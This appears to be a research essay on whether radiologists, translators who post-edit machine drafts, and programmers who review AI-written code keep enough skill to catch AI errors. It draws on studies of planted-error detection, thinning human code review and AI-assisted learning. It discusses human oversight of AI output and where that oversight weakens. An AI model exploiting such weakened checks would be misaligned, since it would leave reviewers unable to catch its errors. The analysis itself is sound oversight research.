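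Enough radiologists now use AI to make a proper test feasible. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* describes a survey in which about 47% of 215 American breast-imaging specialists said they had introduced AI for cancer detection. A hospital could have its radiologists read old mammograms with known outcomes just before it introduces AI and each year afterwards. Where radiologists record an opinion before seeing the AI's, the hospital already has a continuous record of unaided reading. That record would need careful interpretation, because a radiologist who expects help a moment later may not look as hard.

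### Residents who train with AI

For residents, who are doctors training in a specialty, the main risk is never learning the skill, though some experiments suggest that AI can help them learn it. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, one group had full AI assistance for 15 cases and then worked without it. On the later cases, this group was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for a group that never had AI. A third group, which had seen only highlighted growths and an estimated probability of cancer, scored 82.4%.

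Liu and colleagues found the opposite with fractions, where people solved fewer problems after losing their chatbot. The results may differ because the cancer AI supplied labelled examples of something unfamiliar, while the chatbot gave answers to problems that most adults had learned to solve at school. But 15 cases cover only the first steps of learning, and a group with no AI is a weak comparison for a hospital, where a supervising radiologist can also point out the growth and explain it.

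Radiologists learning to recognise cleft lip and palate on fetal scans also did better with AI. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026), over four rounds of training and examination, those who trained with AI detected 86% to 90% of the clefts, compared with 77% to 83% for those who trained conventionally. But the paper describes its comparison of two junior radiologists as "with and without AI support", so the scores may reflect AI help during the examinations as well as learning.

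*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025), a study from Singapore, found that AI raised the share of cancers that senior residents detected from 55.4% to 64.1%, still below the 68.5% that fully qualified radiologists detected without it. The residents' gain was measured while they were using the AI, so it doesn't show whether they learned from it.

AI can also make residents more confident without teaching them anything. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) examined why residents changed their assessments after seeing the AI's. Some changed their rating because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked, which could teach them to see it next time. When residents changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

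Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that people cannot safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to recognise the machine's mistakes. Higher average scores would not show that residents can do this, because the AI reads most scans correctly. A better test would have residents trained with AI and residents trained without it read the same scans unaided, including some that the AI had misread.

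### The supply of new radiologists

AI could also weaken human checking by discouraging doctors from entering radiology. *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a study of a Swedish hospital, cites earlier research in which students hesitated to commit to a career that technology might disrupt. Those students may have become radiologists anyway, so their hesitation is weak evidence, and it remains unclear whether AI has reduced the number of new radiologists.

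According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, several countries already have so few experienced breast radiologists that they struggle to have two people read every mammogram. This shortage is one of the main arguments for adopting AI, so it is hard to tell whether AI reduces the number of radiologists or is adopted because there are too few. A hospital with many AI tools and few radiologists may have bought the tools because it could not fill its posts.

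Recruitment depends on the number of training places as well as the number of doctors who want them. Fewer applicants would reduce the supply of radiologists only if places went unfilled, but a health service that expected AI to halve the reading could cut places even if plenty of doctors still wanted them. Comparing applications and filled places with those in other specialties would reveal either change years before it reduced the number of experienced readers. By the time that number fell, the change could be hard to reverse. The radiologists in the Swedish trial were moderately to highly experienced, so a programme that used the 44% saving to train fewer people could not count on the trial's results once radiologists with that experience had retired.

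## Translators who correct machine output

Translators moved from producing work to checking it before radiologists did, and the change was more widespread. In post-editing, a computer drafts a translation and a translator corrects it, usually with the original text (the source) in one column and the draft in the other. Modern systems rarely produce garbled sentences, so many of the remaining errors are in sentences that read well.

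An English medical abstract contains the sentence "No significant differences were found with respect to principal diagnoses". The Dutch machine draft begins *Er werden significante verschillen gevonden* ("significant differences were found"), leaving out the word *geen* ("no"). The draft now reports the opposite result, but it is grammatical and reads like any other medical abstract, so someone who reads only the Dutch has no reason to change it. To catch the error, the translator has to compare the draft with the English.

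In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted this error in drafts that 24 professional translators then corrected, half in Dutch and half in Italian. Only ten of the 24 restored the missing "no". All of them knew the English word, so the other 14 probably didn't read the source closely enough. Someone translating from scratch has to read the source closely, but a post-editor can find the draft plausible and barely glance at the source. If years of post-editing do harm translators, they may lose the habit of close reading before they lose any knowledge of the language.

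### How much translation is now post-editing

ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025) covered 654 freelancers and 179 translation companies. Freelancers used machine translation in 54% of their work and companies in 50% of their projects. The share had been just over 30% in the 2023 survey and 40% in 2024, according to Lesznyák's *The status of post-editing in the language industry* (2026). Clients did not force most of this increase, since they supplied a machine draft for 24% of freelancers' projects, the same share as a year earlier. Over that year, the proportion of freelancers who chose to use machine translation themselves rose from 58% to 69%. ELIS Research warns that its figures are participants' own estimates and come mainly from small European businesses.

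Translators can use machine translation without post-editing, for example by consulting a draft for one difficult sentence and writing the rest themselves. A British survey that asked specifically about post-editing got a much lower figure. Sakamoto and colleagues surveyed 381 members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting, the professional body that produced ITI (2026). *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) reports that post-editing made up 23.5% of these members' work on average. Nearly two-thirds said it was less than a quarter of their work, and close to a fifth said it was more than half. Bowker and Rodrigues's own survey found that more Quebec translators agreed than disagreed that their work was shifting towards post-editing.

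China seems to have gone further. The newspaper article *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026) reports that companies there deliver almost 30% of translation tasks by technology alone and about 40% by machine translation followed by post-editing, citing figures that the dean of a Beijing translation school presented in June 2026.

Post-editing is therefore common but has not replaced translation from scratch, at least in Europe. This matters for forecasting skill loss because Tatel found that even occasional practice slowed the decline considerably. A British translator who post-edits for a quarter of the week still gets plenty of practice. The fifth who post-edit for more than half their time would be a better group to study for skill loss.

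### The errors that editors miss

Nearly all the translators Sarti and colleagues tested had more than two years' experience, and most regularly did post-editing. They edited machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts, in which the researchers had planted 13 serious errors, such as wrong numbers and reversed meanings. Six translators saw plain drafts, and the other 18 saw drafts with possible errors highlighted. Software produced the highlights for two groups of six, while the third group's highlights were based on changes that earlier human editors had made.

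The six translators without highlights fixed 44% of the planted errors, and the three groups with highlights fixed between 60% and 63%. The share fixed varied greatly with the kind of error.

| Planted error | Fixed by translators without highlights | Fixed by translators with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Added text that was not in the source | 6 of 6 | 14 of 18 |
| Wrong number | 4 of 6 | 15 of 18 |
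| Verb with the opposite meaning | 4 of 6 | 14 of 18 |
| "No" removed | 3 of 6 | 7 of 18 |
| Two numbers swapped | 1 of 6 | 9 of 18 |
| Wrong acronym | 0 of 6 | 6 of 18 |

Four of the 13 errors were wrong acronyms, which the translators without highlights almost never fixed. Without those four, their score rises from 44% to 61%, and the other groups' scores rise to between 70% and 74%. The measured share of errors that editors miss therefore depends heavily on which errors the tester chose, and with six people in each group, it is also imprecise.

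Highlighting errors did not solve the problem. One tool marked all 13 errors in both languages, yet the translators who used it fixed only 60% of them. Several participants complained that the tools often marked correct words, so they may have learned to ignore the highlights. Highlights may also make translators more likely to miss unmarked errors. Another tool failed to highlight the added text, and only three of its six users removed it, whereas all six translators with no highlights did. This comparison covers one error and a few people, but it resembles the finding that British mammography readers missed cancers the AI had left unmarked.

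Planted errors are a small share of the errors in a machine draft, so Sarti and colleagues also had other translators mark the errors in a sample of 148 passages. They counted 55 major errors in the Italian drafts and an average of 19 after post-editing without highlights. In Dutch, the number fell from 39 to 24. The editors may have introduced some of the errors counted after post-editing.

It is unclear how much experience helps an editor catch errors. Almost all of these translators were experienced and they still missed many errors, but the study did not compare them with beginners. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared translators with specialists in natural language processing (the branch of computing that deals with human language) on specialised texts. The translators left 37% of faulty items unchanged (131 of 358), compared with 19% for the specialists (68 of 353).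 The specialists were slightly more likely to introduce an error into a correct item (33 cases against 26), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The translators' training evidently did not make them better checkers than the specialists in this test. Subject knowledge may have mattered more, since a wrong technical term can look fine to anyone outside the field. The specialists may also have caught more errors simply because they changed more of the text.

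Better machine translation can make checking harder. When researchers repeated a 2014 experiment on student post-editors using drafts from Google's newer neural system, the finished texts contained fewer errors than in 2014, but the students were worse at correcting the machine's errors. In *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026), a presentation by Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists, a marketing translator also says that AI errors are harder to detect, especially for people outside the profession. An editor's record on drafts from older systems may therefore be a poor guide to how well they will check drafts from newer ones.

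### Keeping the machine's wording

Editors leave most of a machine draft as it is. Without highlights, the translators in Sarti and colleagues' study changed about 5% of the Italian text and 14% of the Dutch. Highlights more than doubled editing in Italian and reduced it by about a third in Dutch. The researchers suggest that cultural differences may explain this, but each group had only three translators per language, so individual habits could explain it too.

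A good post-editor leaves correct sentences alone, so making few changes is not a sign of carelessness. But Green, Heer and Manning found in 2013 that a machine's suggestion primes translators, and their final version tends to resemble it. Editors who start from a finished sentence also get less practice writing their own.

Earlier research cited by Sarti and colleagues found that post-editing makes translators more productive while preserving quality. Post-edited text can be slightly more faithful to the source, though text translated from scratch reads a little more naturally. These comparisons usually look at finished texts from a short experiment. For example, in *How does the post-editing of neural machine translation compare with from-scratch translation?*, Jia, Carl and Wang (2019) studied 30 first-year postgraduate students working from English into Chinese. Such an experiment cannot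 show how either way of working affects a translator over ten years.

### An unmeasured rate of loss

Although translators have long used machine drafts, no published study appears to have tested working translators without machine help, then tested them again after years of post-editing. How fast they lose skill, if they lose any, is therefore unmeasured.

Translators do describe a change in themselves. One participant in Sarti and colleagues' study wrote that post-editing "makes you less in touch with the texts". That describes how the work feels, and translators may not be good judges of their own checking. Most who worked with highlights said these had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, but the groups with highlights fixed at least 16 percentage points more of the planted errors than the group without. If translators don't notice when a tool improves their checking,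 they might not notice a slow decline either.

Translation companies could fill part of the gap from their archives. Many store past translations sentence by sentence so that translators can reuse them, and some of those sentences date from before machine drafts became common. A company could ask its long-serving translators to translate similar passages from scratch, then have reviewers score the old and new versions without knowing which is which. It could also test checking ability by planting errors in machine drafts, but the archives contain no earlier scores for comparison.

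The evidence on students is no better. *The role of language competence in post-editing performance* (Lesznyák, 2026) is part of a study that followed trainees' development in both translation and post-editing. In it, Lesznyák argues that researchers too often treat translation skill as separate from command of the languages. Following the same students over time can show whether they are learning. But to find out whether post-editing prevents them from learning to translate, researchers would have to train one group mainly on post-editing and another mainly on translation, then give both the same tests. No such experiment seems to exist, and it is becoming harder to run. Students told ELIS Research that machine translation was the most widely used technology in their courses, so few future graduates will have trained without it.

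Employers' ratings are one hint that graduates still learn the basics. The translation companies in the same survey were very critical of the master's graduates they had hired in 2024, but rated the graduates' command of the source and target languages above average. Their complaints were about things like industry knowledge and project management. These are general impressions, and a graduate who knows both languages well can still overlook a missing "no".

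### Post-editing as a skill of its own

Some researchers object to describing post-editing as unskilled translation. Jean Nitzke and Silvia Hansen-Schirra, whose guide to the subject appears in Slator's *Post-Editing Machine Translation Research 2022*, call it a complex task that requires specific competences. Robert, Schrijver and Ureel, in *Comparing L2 translation, translation revision, and post-editing competences in translation trainees*, note that researchers have developed separate competence models for translating, revising another person's translation, and post-editing.

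If this view is right, translators who post-edit every day are getting useful practice. They may learn where machines go wrong and look there sooner, even as they get slower at writing their own first drafts. A test of translation from scratch would then overstate the damage to their checking ability.

The tests of planted errors neither support nor refute this. The regular post-editors in Sarti and colleagues' study missed more than half of the errors without highlights, but translators who never post-edit might have missed more. Nitzke and Hansen-Schirra recommend that post-editors be skilled translators, so even on their account the new skill builds on the old one. Whether someone could learn to post-edit without first learning to translate is a separate question.

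### Pay and departures

A profession can also run short of checkers because people leave. Almost one in four freelancers in the ELIS survey was considering giving up freelance work, and only 57% said they had earned enough from it. In Bowker and Rodrigues's survey of Quebec translators, run in November and December 2025, 29.4% were thinking of leaving because of AI and another 17.8% were undecided. By contrast, about two-thirds of the British respondents expected to stay for at least five years, according to ITI's January 2026 summary. Their overall satisfaction was moderately high, though only a quarter felt that their pay was fair for their experience.

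Translators who are thinking of leaving may not leave, and those worried about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. Only 175 of roughly 2,750 members of the Quebec association completed the questionnaire. On the other hand, surveys sent to members of a profession miss the people who have already left.

Pay has fallen in China, though perhaps by less than reported. *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article about four Chinese translators, reports a drop from 350–500 yuan per thousand characters to 150–200 or less. The earlier figure is one company's 2017 price for high-end work, and the later one is a general rate. The article also cites as causes the pandemic, which stopped the in-person meetings interpreters depended on, and foreign companies cutting back their business in China.

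Translators can earn less even when clients need as much translation as before. Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025* reports that 43% of freelancers and agencies had fewer requests from customers, but about three-quarters of corporate and public-sector teams saw stable or rising demand inside their organisations. Some of the work has moved to the clients, who may run it through their own AI. If they do, people with no training in translation may be doing more of the checking.

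### Fewer places to learn

Average intake to the bachelor's programmes in the ELIS survey fell by 13%, from 117 students to 102. The master's figures do not fit well with fear of AI as the main cause, though it is an obvious possibility. Intake fell for master's degrees in interpreting and for those that combine it with translation, but not for translation degrees. Fear of AI should have reduced translation intake most, because machines have taken over far more written than spoken work.

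Britain's shortage of language students also has other causes. CIOL describes falling numbers in schools and universities and closures of university language departments, but says that interest in languages is stronger elsewhere, particularly in multilingual regions. AI is available in all of these places, so it cannot easily explain why interest is weaker in English-speaking countries. The Middlebury Institute in Monterey, a well-known American school, will end its in-person graduate programmes in 2027. The Chinese newspaper article reports that many in the profession blame AI, but the institute also teaches subjects other than translation.

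The link with AI is clearer in the loss of beginners' work. Bowker and Rodrigues point out that trainees used to learn on simple, general texts, which AI increasingly translates. The Chinese translators say clients want people with years of experience, but the cheap jobs that once provided it have become scarce or pay as little as 30 or 40 yuan per thousand characters.

Work placements are becoming scarcer too. The share of companies in the ELIS survey that took no interns rose from 25% to 35% in a year. The main reason they gave was a lack of staff or resources, and a growing number said that remote work made internships impractical. Of the 48 translators surveyed in Quebec who were in a position to supervise students, the arrival of AI had made 10 less willing to do so, 13 unwilling and 7 more willing. Quebec's professional association accepts a degree as a route to certification only if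 it includes a work placement, so a shortage of supervisors could limit the number of new certified translators even if enough students enrolled.

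## Programmers who review AI-written code

Programmers have moved from producing work to checking it even faster than translators did. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on a software company that labelled almost none of its code changes as AI-written in early 2025 and about 90% by April 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to statements cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

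A programmer describes the change they want, and an AI agent edits the files, runs the tests and submits a pull request. This is a proposed set of changes that someone usually has to approve before it joins the main program. The reviewer can read every line or rely on the pull request's description and the test results. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

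They also report that Anthropic's model, Claude, "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request, while a person supervised, corrected and approved the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person can do all this without understanding the output.

### A million lines in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year to rewrite it. Claude did it in 11 days under Sumner's supervision, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at its fastest. The final pull request added more than a million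 lines.

Suppose a careful reviewer can read 500 lines of code an hour. That reviewer would need more than two and a half hours to read one minute of Claude's fastest output, and 250 eight-hour days to read a million lines.

Sumner relied on other checks instead. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed every line, with instructions to assume that the code was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled without errors and looked plausible but would have released the same piece of memory twice, which can crash a program. Bun's existing tests also made about a million checks of the program's behaviour. Sumner read samples of the output for problems and, when something went wrong, changed the instructions that had produced the code rather than correcting it by hand.

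Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since June 2026. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed, and Willison (2026), a software developer, found signs of the new version in an installed copy. This is good evidence that the port works in ordinary use, but weak evidence about rare faults.

A port is unusually easy to check without reading the code, because the old program defines what the new one should do. A new feature has no such reference, and its tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors, and machine-checked proofs can rule out some other faults, but a person still has to decide whether the program does what its users need.

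Sumner was also unusually well prepared to supervise. Sumner had written the first version of Bun in a year, before AI could help, and so knew how the program should behave and where it tended to fail. The first generation of plant monitors that Bainbridge describes had the same advantage, because they had run the plant by hand.

### More changes, less review

A study by He and colleagues examined code review at a company where the whole organisation works with AI, using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

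The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the company turned to automated review.

| Type of review | Share of pull requests before | Share at the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Review by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
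| Approval by a person without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of pull requests tripled, so the number without human review grew roughly ninefold. Almost all of the decline in human review was in reviews with a written comment. Bodkin and colleagues found a similar trend in leading open-source AI projects, where people wrote fewer review comments per line as the amount of code grew.

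These figures don't show that reviewers were getting less practice at careful review. The median reviewer at the company still wrote about three commented reviews a month, while the number of pull requests they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may also have read some of those pull requests carefully. After the first human review, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to be merged than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, which suggests that reviewers weren't simply approving them without checking. Reviewers probably did lose practice at writing code themselves, but the study didn't measure that.

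Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that reverted a change, undoing it after it had joined the main program, fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the measure could miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain.

Programmers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo the change rather than repair it. A team that has become worse at recognising faults might therefore revert less. Some faults, such as security holes that nobody has exploited yet, also take a long time to appear. If AI adds many safe changes, the share of changes that are reverted can fall even if the riskier changes are getting worse.

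Developers may also have repaired faulty changes instead of reverting them. At the level of AI use the company reached in April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that each developer submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They could not tell whether the fixes corrected old faults or new ones in AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers could not see whether a fix concerned the same files as the earlier change.

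Even if quality did hold steady, the automated reviewers may be the reason. A revert rate measures the whole process, including the AI, the tests and the users who report problems, so it can't show whether the human reviewers would have caught the errors themselves.

### Errors that pass the tests

Seeded errors give a more direct measure. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied tests did not detect. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions, and participants could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

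The programmers found and corrected 28 of the 71 hidden errors, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed an error, they rated their confidence that the code was right at four or five out of five. An organisation therefore cannot find its weak reviewers by asking them how sure they are.

Participants who rated themselves as beginners in Python corrected 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many errors participants corrected. This is some evidence that checking code depends more on knowing how to program than on being used to delegating to AI, but only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced.

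In two other tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the tests. Participants caught a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when they met it immediately after such a failure, but in only one of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. The second figure comes from just six people. Nobody loses programming skill during one short task, so if the difference is real, the visible failure had made participants more attentive and one success was enough to relax them again.

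Participants caught 28% of the hidden errors in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them how their earlier solutions had done. The feedback may have made them more careful, or they may have become used to the tasks. Either way, one score from a test like this can understate a reviewer's ability. The experiment lasted only one session, so it cannot show whether years of working with agents make people worse at catching errors.

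### What experienced programmers say and do

Evidence on whether experienced programmers lose skill comes mainly from their own accounts and from how they behave when asked to work without AI.

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. It describes a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it, which in turn requires the coding skills that may fade with heavy use. One employee was less concerned about being able to work alone than about using AI safely: "I worry much more about the oversight and supervision problem".

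Another programmer explained how the loss might come about. Someone who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant, but gradually learns how the whole system works by reading it. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the programmer never does that reading. Bainbridge argued that operators learn about a plant in much the same way, by working on it.

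Other employees were less worried. One said, "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer", but thought the skills could return if needed. Research on relearning supports that. Another had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code well. Some employees occasionally did a task by hand to stay sharp, even when they knew Claude could do it.

The interviews are better evidence of what programmers fear than of what has happened to them. Anthropic did not test anyone's skills or say how many employees were worried, and the answers were not anonymous. More than half of those surveyed said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work to Claude, so they were still getting plenty of practice. Programmers who hand over far more work today might answer differently.

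METR, a non-profit research organisation, ran into a related problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds programmers up (METR, 2026). From August 2025, it asked developers to list tasks from their own open-source projects, then randomly chose which ones they could do with AI. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR concluded that its results were unreliable and began to redesign the study.

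Programmers can be reluctant to work without AI and still be able to. One participant compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 also contributed to the reluctance. But programmers who avoid working by hand get less practice at it. Any loss of skill is also harder to measure, because the programmers who depend most on AI are probably the least likely to volunteer for a test without it.

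A loss of skill could make AI look more useful than it is. METR's studies compare how long tasks take developers with and without AI. In the first study, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the second, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for ten developers who had also taken part in the first, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. AI had improved between the studies, which probably explains most of any change. But if these developers had become slower at working by hand, that would also have made AI look more helpful. The Polish colonoscopy researchers raised the same concern about trials of AI in medicine.

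An outage of the AI service or an employer's ban on it would avoid relying on volunteers, because everyone would lose the tool at once. A short outage would be a poor test, since many programmers would put off their work until the service returned. Those who kept working might do badly because they didn't try hard, as some of the 1,222 participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments seem to have done when they lost their chatbot. A ban lasting several weeks would be more informative, provided the employer had tested the same people before they began using AI.

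### Learning an unfamiliar library

Researchers have better evidence on whether programmers acquire a skill than on how fast they lose it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week. All of them had to learn Trio, which none had used before. Trio is a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once.

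Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with the Trio library. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. All participants then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the ideas behind the library.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. A gap this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.01). It may be slightly smaller than those averages suggest, because the paper also gives it as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that chance could explain. However, everyone in the AI group completed the second task, while four of the 26 people in the other group ran out of time.

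The widest gap was on questions about finding errors, the part of the quiz closest to reviewing an AI's code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. People in that group typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and more of their errors involved the concepts behind Trio. The researchers had not planned to compare scores by question type, and each type made up only part of a short quiz.

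Results depended heavily on what people asked the assistant to do. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI group into six patterns.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
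| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with a few questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, much the same as the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the stronger programmers may simply have asked better questions. People who copied out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it in.

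Shen and Tamkin measured failure to learn a skill. Nobody in the trial had known Trio, so nobody could have forgotten it, and a session of about an hour cannot show how quickly an expert's knowledge fades over years. The trial is still relevant to experts. More than half the participants had at least seven years' experience of coding, although Anthropic's summary describes them as mostly junior, and the people without AI scored higher at every level of experience. New libraries appear all the time, and a senior reviewer who has AI handle each one could become unable to check the code that uses them, without having forgotten anything.

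The gap is more likely due to missed learning than to people making less effort after losing the assistant. Those who had used the AI to understand the code also lost the assistant, yet they did well on the quiz. Reduced effort might still explain part of the gap, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

The effect may be different at work. The researchers paid participants a flat fee and asked them to finish as fast as they could, so participants had less reason to learn Trio than someone who would need it the following week. But the assistant only answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents, which leave the programmer even less to do, to reduce learning more.

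The researchers' pilot studies also showed that an AI-off test can be hard to enforce. In the first, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. The researchers had to switch to a recruitment service that allowed screen recording.

### Fewer beginners

An employer could easily overlook this kind of failure. Kevin Crowston of Syracuse University told Lenharo that people can perform well because they are "borrowing skills from the AI" without developing those skills. Senior colleagues may also have fewer chances to notice. One senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that junior staff asked questions less often, but thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster.

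Young people may also find it harder to get jobs where they would learn. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

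Fewer students are also choosing to study computing. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science in the United States fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026 and by 18% over two years, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment data from colleges. Undergraduate enrolment as a whole rose slightly, so a general shortage of students can't explain the fall. Press reports blame AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs, but enrolment figures alone can't confirm that, and the field had been growing unusually fast before the decline.

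Any effect on code review will take years to appear. A student who started a four-year degree in 2026 would graduate in 2030 and then need several years of experience to become a senior reviewer. If companies still need senior reviewers in the mid-2030s, they will recruit them from these smaller classes.

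## Whether people who stop doing the work can still check it

Most of the studies so far measured how well people do a task themselves. The colonoscopy doctors looked for polyps with the AI off, the pilots flew by hand, and METR's developers wrote code. But forecasting the competence window requires knowing how well people find errors in work they did not do. Several experiments measured this by planting errors for people to find, but none followed the same people for years as they stopped doing the work.

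If checking work takes nearly as much competence as doing it, a fall in people's unaided performance is a good warning that they are also getting worse at checking. But if checking is an easier, separate skill, an organisation could let its staff forget how to write code and still rely on their reviews.

### Bounded and unbounded checks

Each of these views is right about some tasks. In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, Osano (2026) distinguishes bounded checks, which confirm an answer without redoing the work, from unbounded ones. In an eigenvector problem, for example, a student is given a table of numbers A and must find a vector v and a number λ that satisfy Av = λv. Finding them may take a page of algebra, but a student who could not have found them can still multiply out both sides and see whether they match.

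An unbounded check has no such shortcut. Suppose an AI models a population with an exponential curve, which rises faster and faster, when the real population will level off. The arithmetic may be perfect, so to notice the mistake the student has to know what limits growth and which curves describe it. That is most of the knowledge needed to build the model. Osano says much the same about deciding whether a step in a proof is valid, and adds that "a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid".

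The evidence that people who stop doing the work lose the ability to check it comes mostly from people who never had the skill. Osano cites a 2003 study by Selden and Selden of undergraduates who had to decide whether an argument proved a theorem. Their judgements could be poor, and they sometimes went by format and symbols instead of logic. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who learned a library with AI fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors, but this also concerns skills they hadn't learned. Neither study shows that experts lose the ability when they stop doing the work.

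However, people can sometimes check work well without the training needed to do it. For example, one group of language-technology specialists overlooked fewer machine-translation errors than professional translators did. Similarly, students who used calculators instead of doing long calculations by hand did not, on the whole, lose their sense of whether an answer looked right.

Osano replies that those students had learned arithmetic first, and that they still had to set up the problem and write the proof themselves when they used a calculator. Generative AI offers plausible output for every part of the task and does not signal where it becomes unreliable. This is a good reason to make beginners do the work before they delegate it, but it applies less to experts, who have already done that work.

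The disagreement about experts is over whether checking work gives them enough practice to keep the knowledge they need to check it. Casner and colleagues suggested that it might for pilots who actively follow what the autopilot is doing. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would compare experts who only check with equally experienced experts who also do some of the work by hand.

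### What a checker can rely on

How much competence a check takes depends on what the checker has to go on.

| Basis of the check | Example | What the checker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| An observable outcome | Triggering a reported security flaw to see whether it is real | An idea of what to try and what should happen |
| A formal proof | A computer confirms every step of the reasoning | Judgement of whether the proved statement is the right one |
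| A comparison with a source | A translator compares a machine draft with the original | Command of both languages, and the patience to compare them |
| Expert judgement | A researcher chooses between two proposals | Most of what it takes to do the work |

Many jobs combine several of these. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model, to search software for security flaws. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 flaws that the model had reported in open-source software and rated as high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. The model had therefore overstated the severity of almost a third of the real flaws. An expert can often confirm that a flaw exists by triggering it, but its severity depends on what an attacker could do with it.

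These figures measure the model's mistakes as judged by experts, not how many mistakes the experts missed. Measuring that would require secretly adding some convincing false reports to those the experts review. The experts were also short of time and had assessed 28% of the 6,202 flaws that the model rated as high or critical.

A quick check is useful only if people do it. Comparing an English sentence with its Dutch or Italian translation takes seconds, yet 14 of the 24 translators in Sarti and colleagues' study failed to restore a "no" that was missing from the translation.

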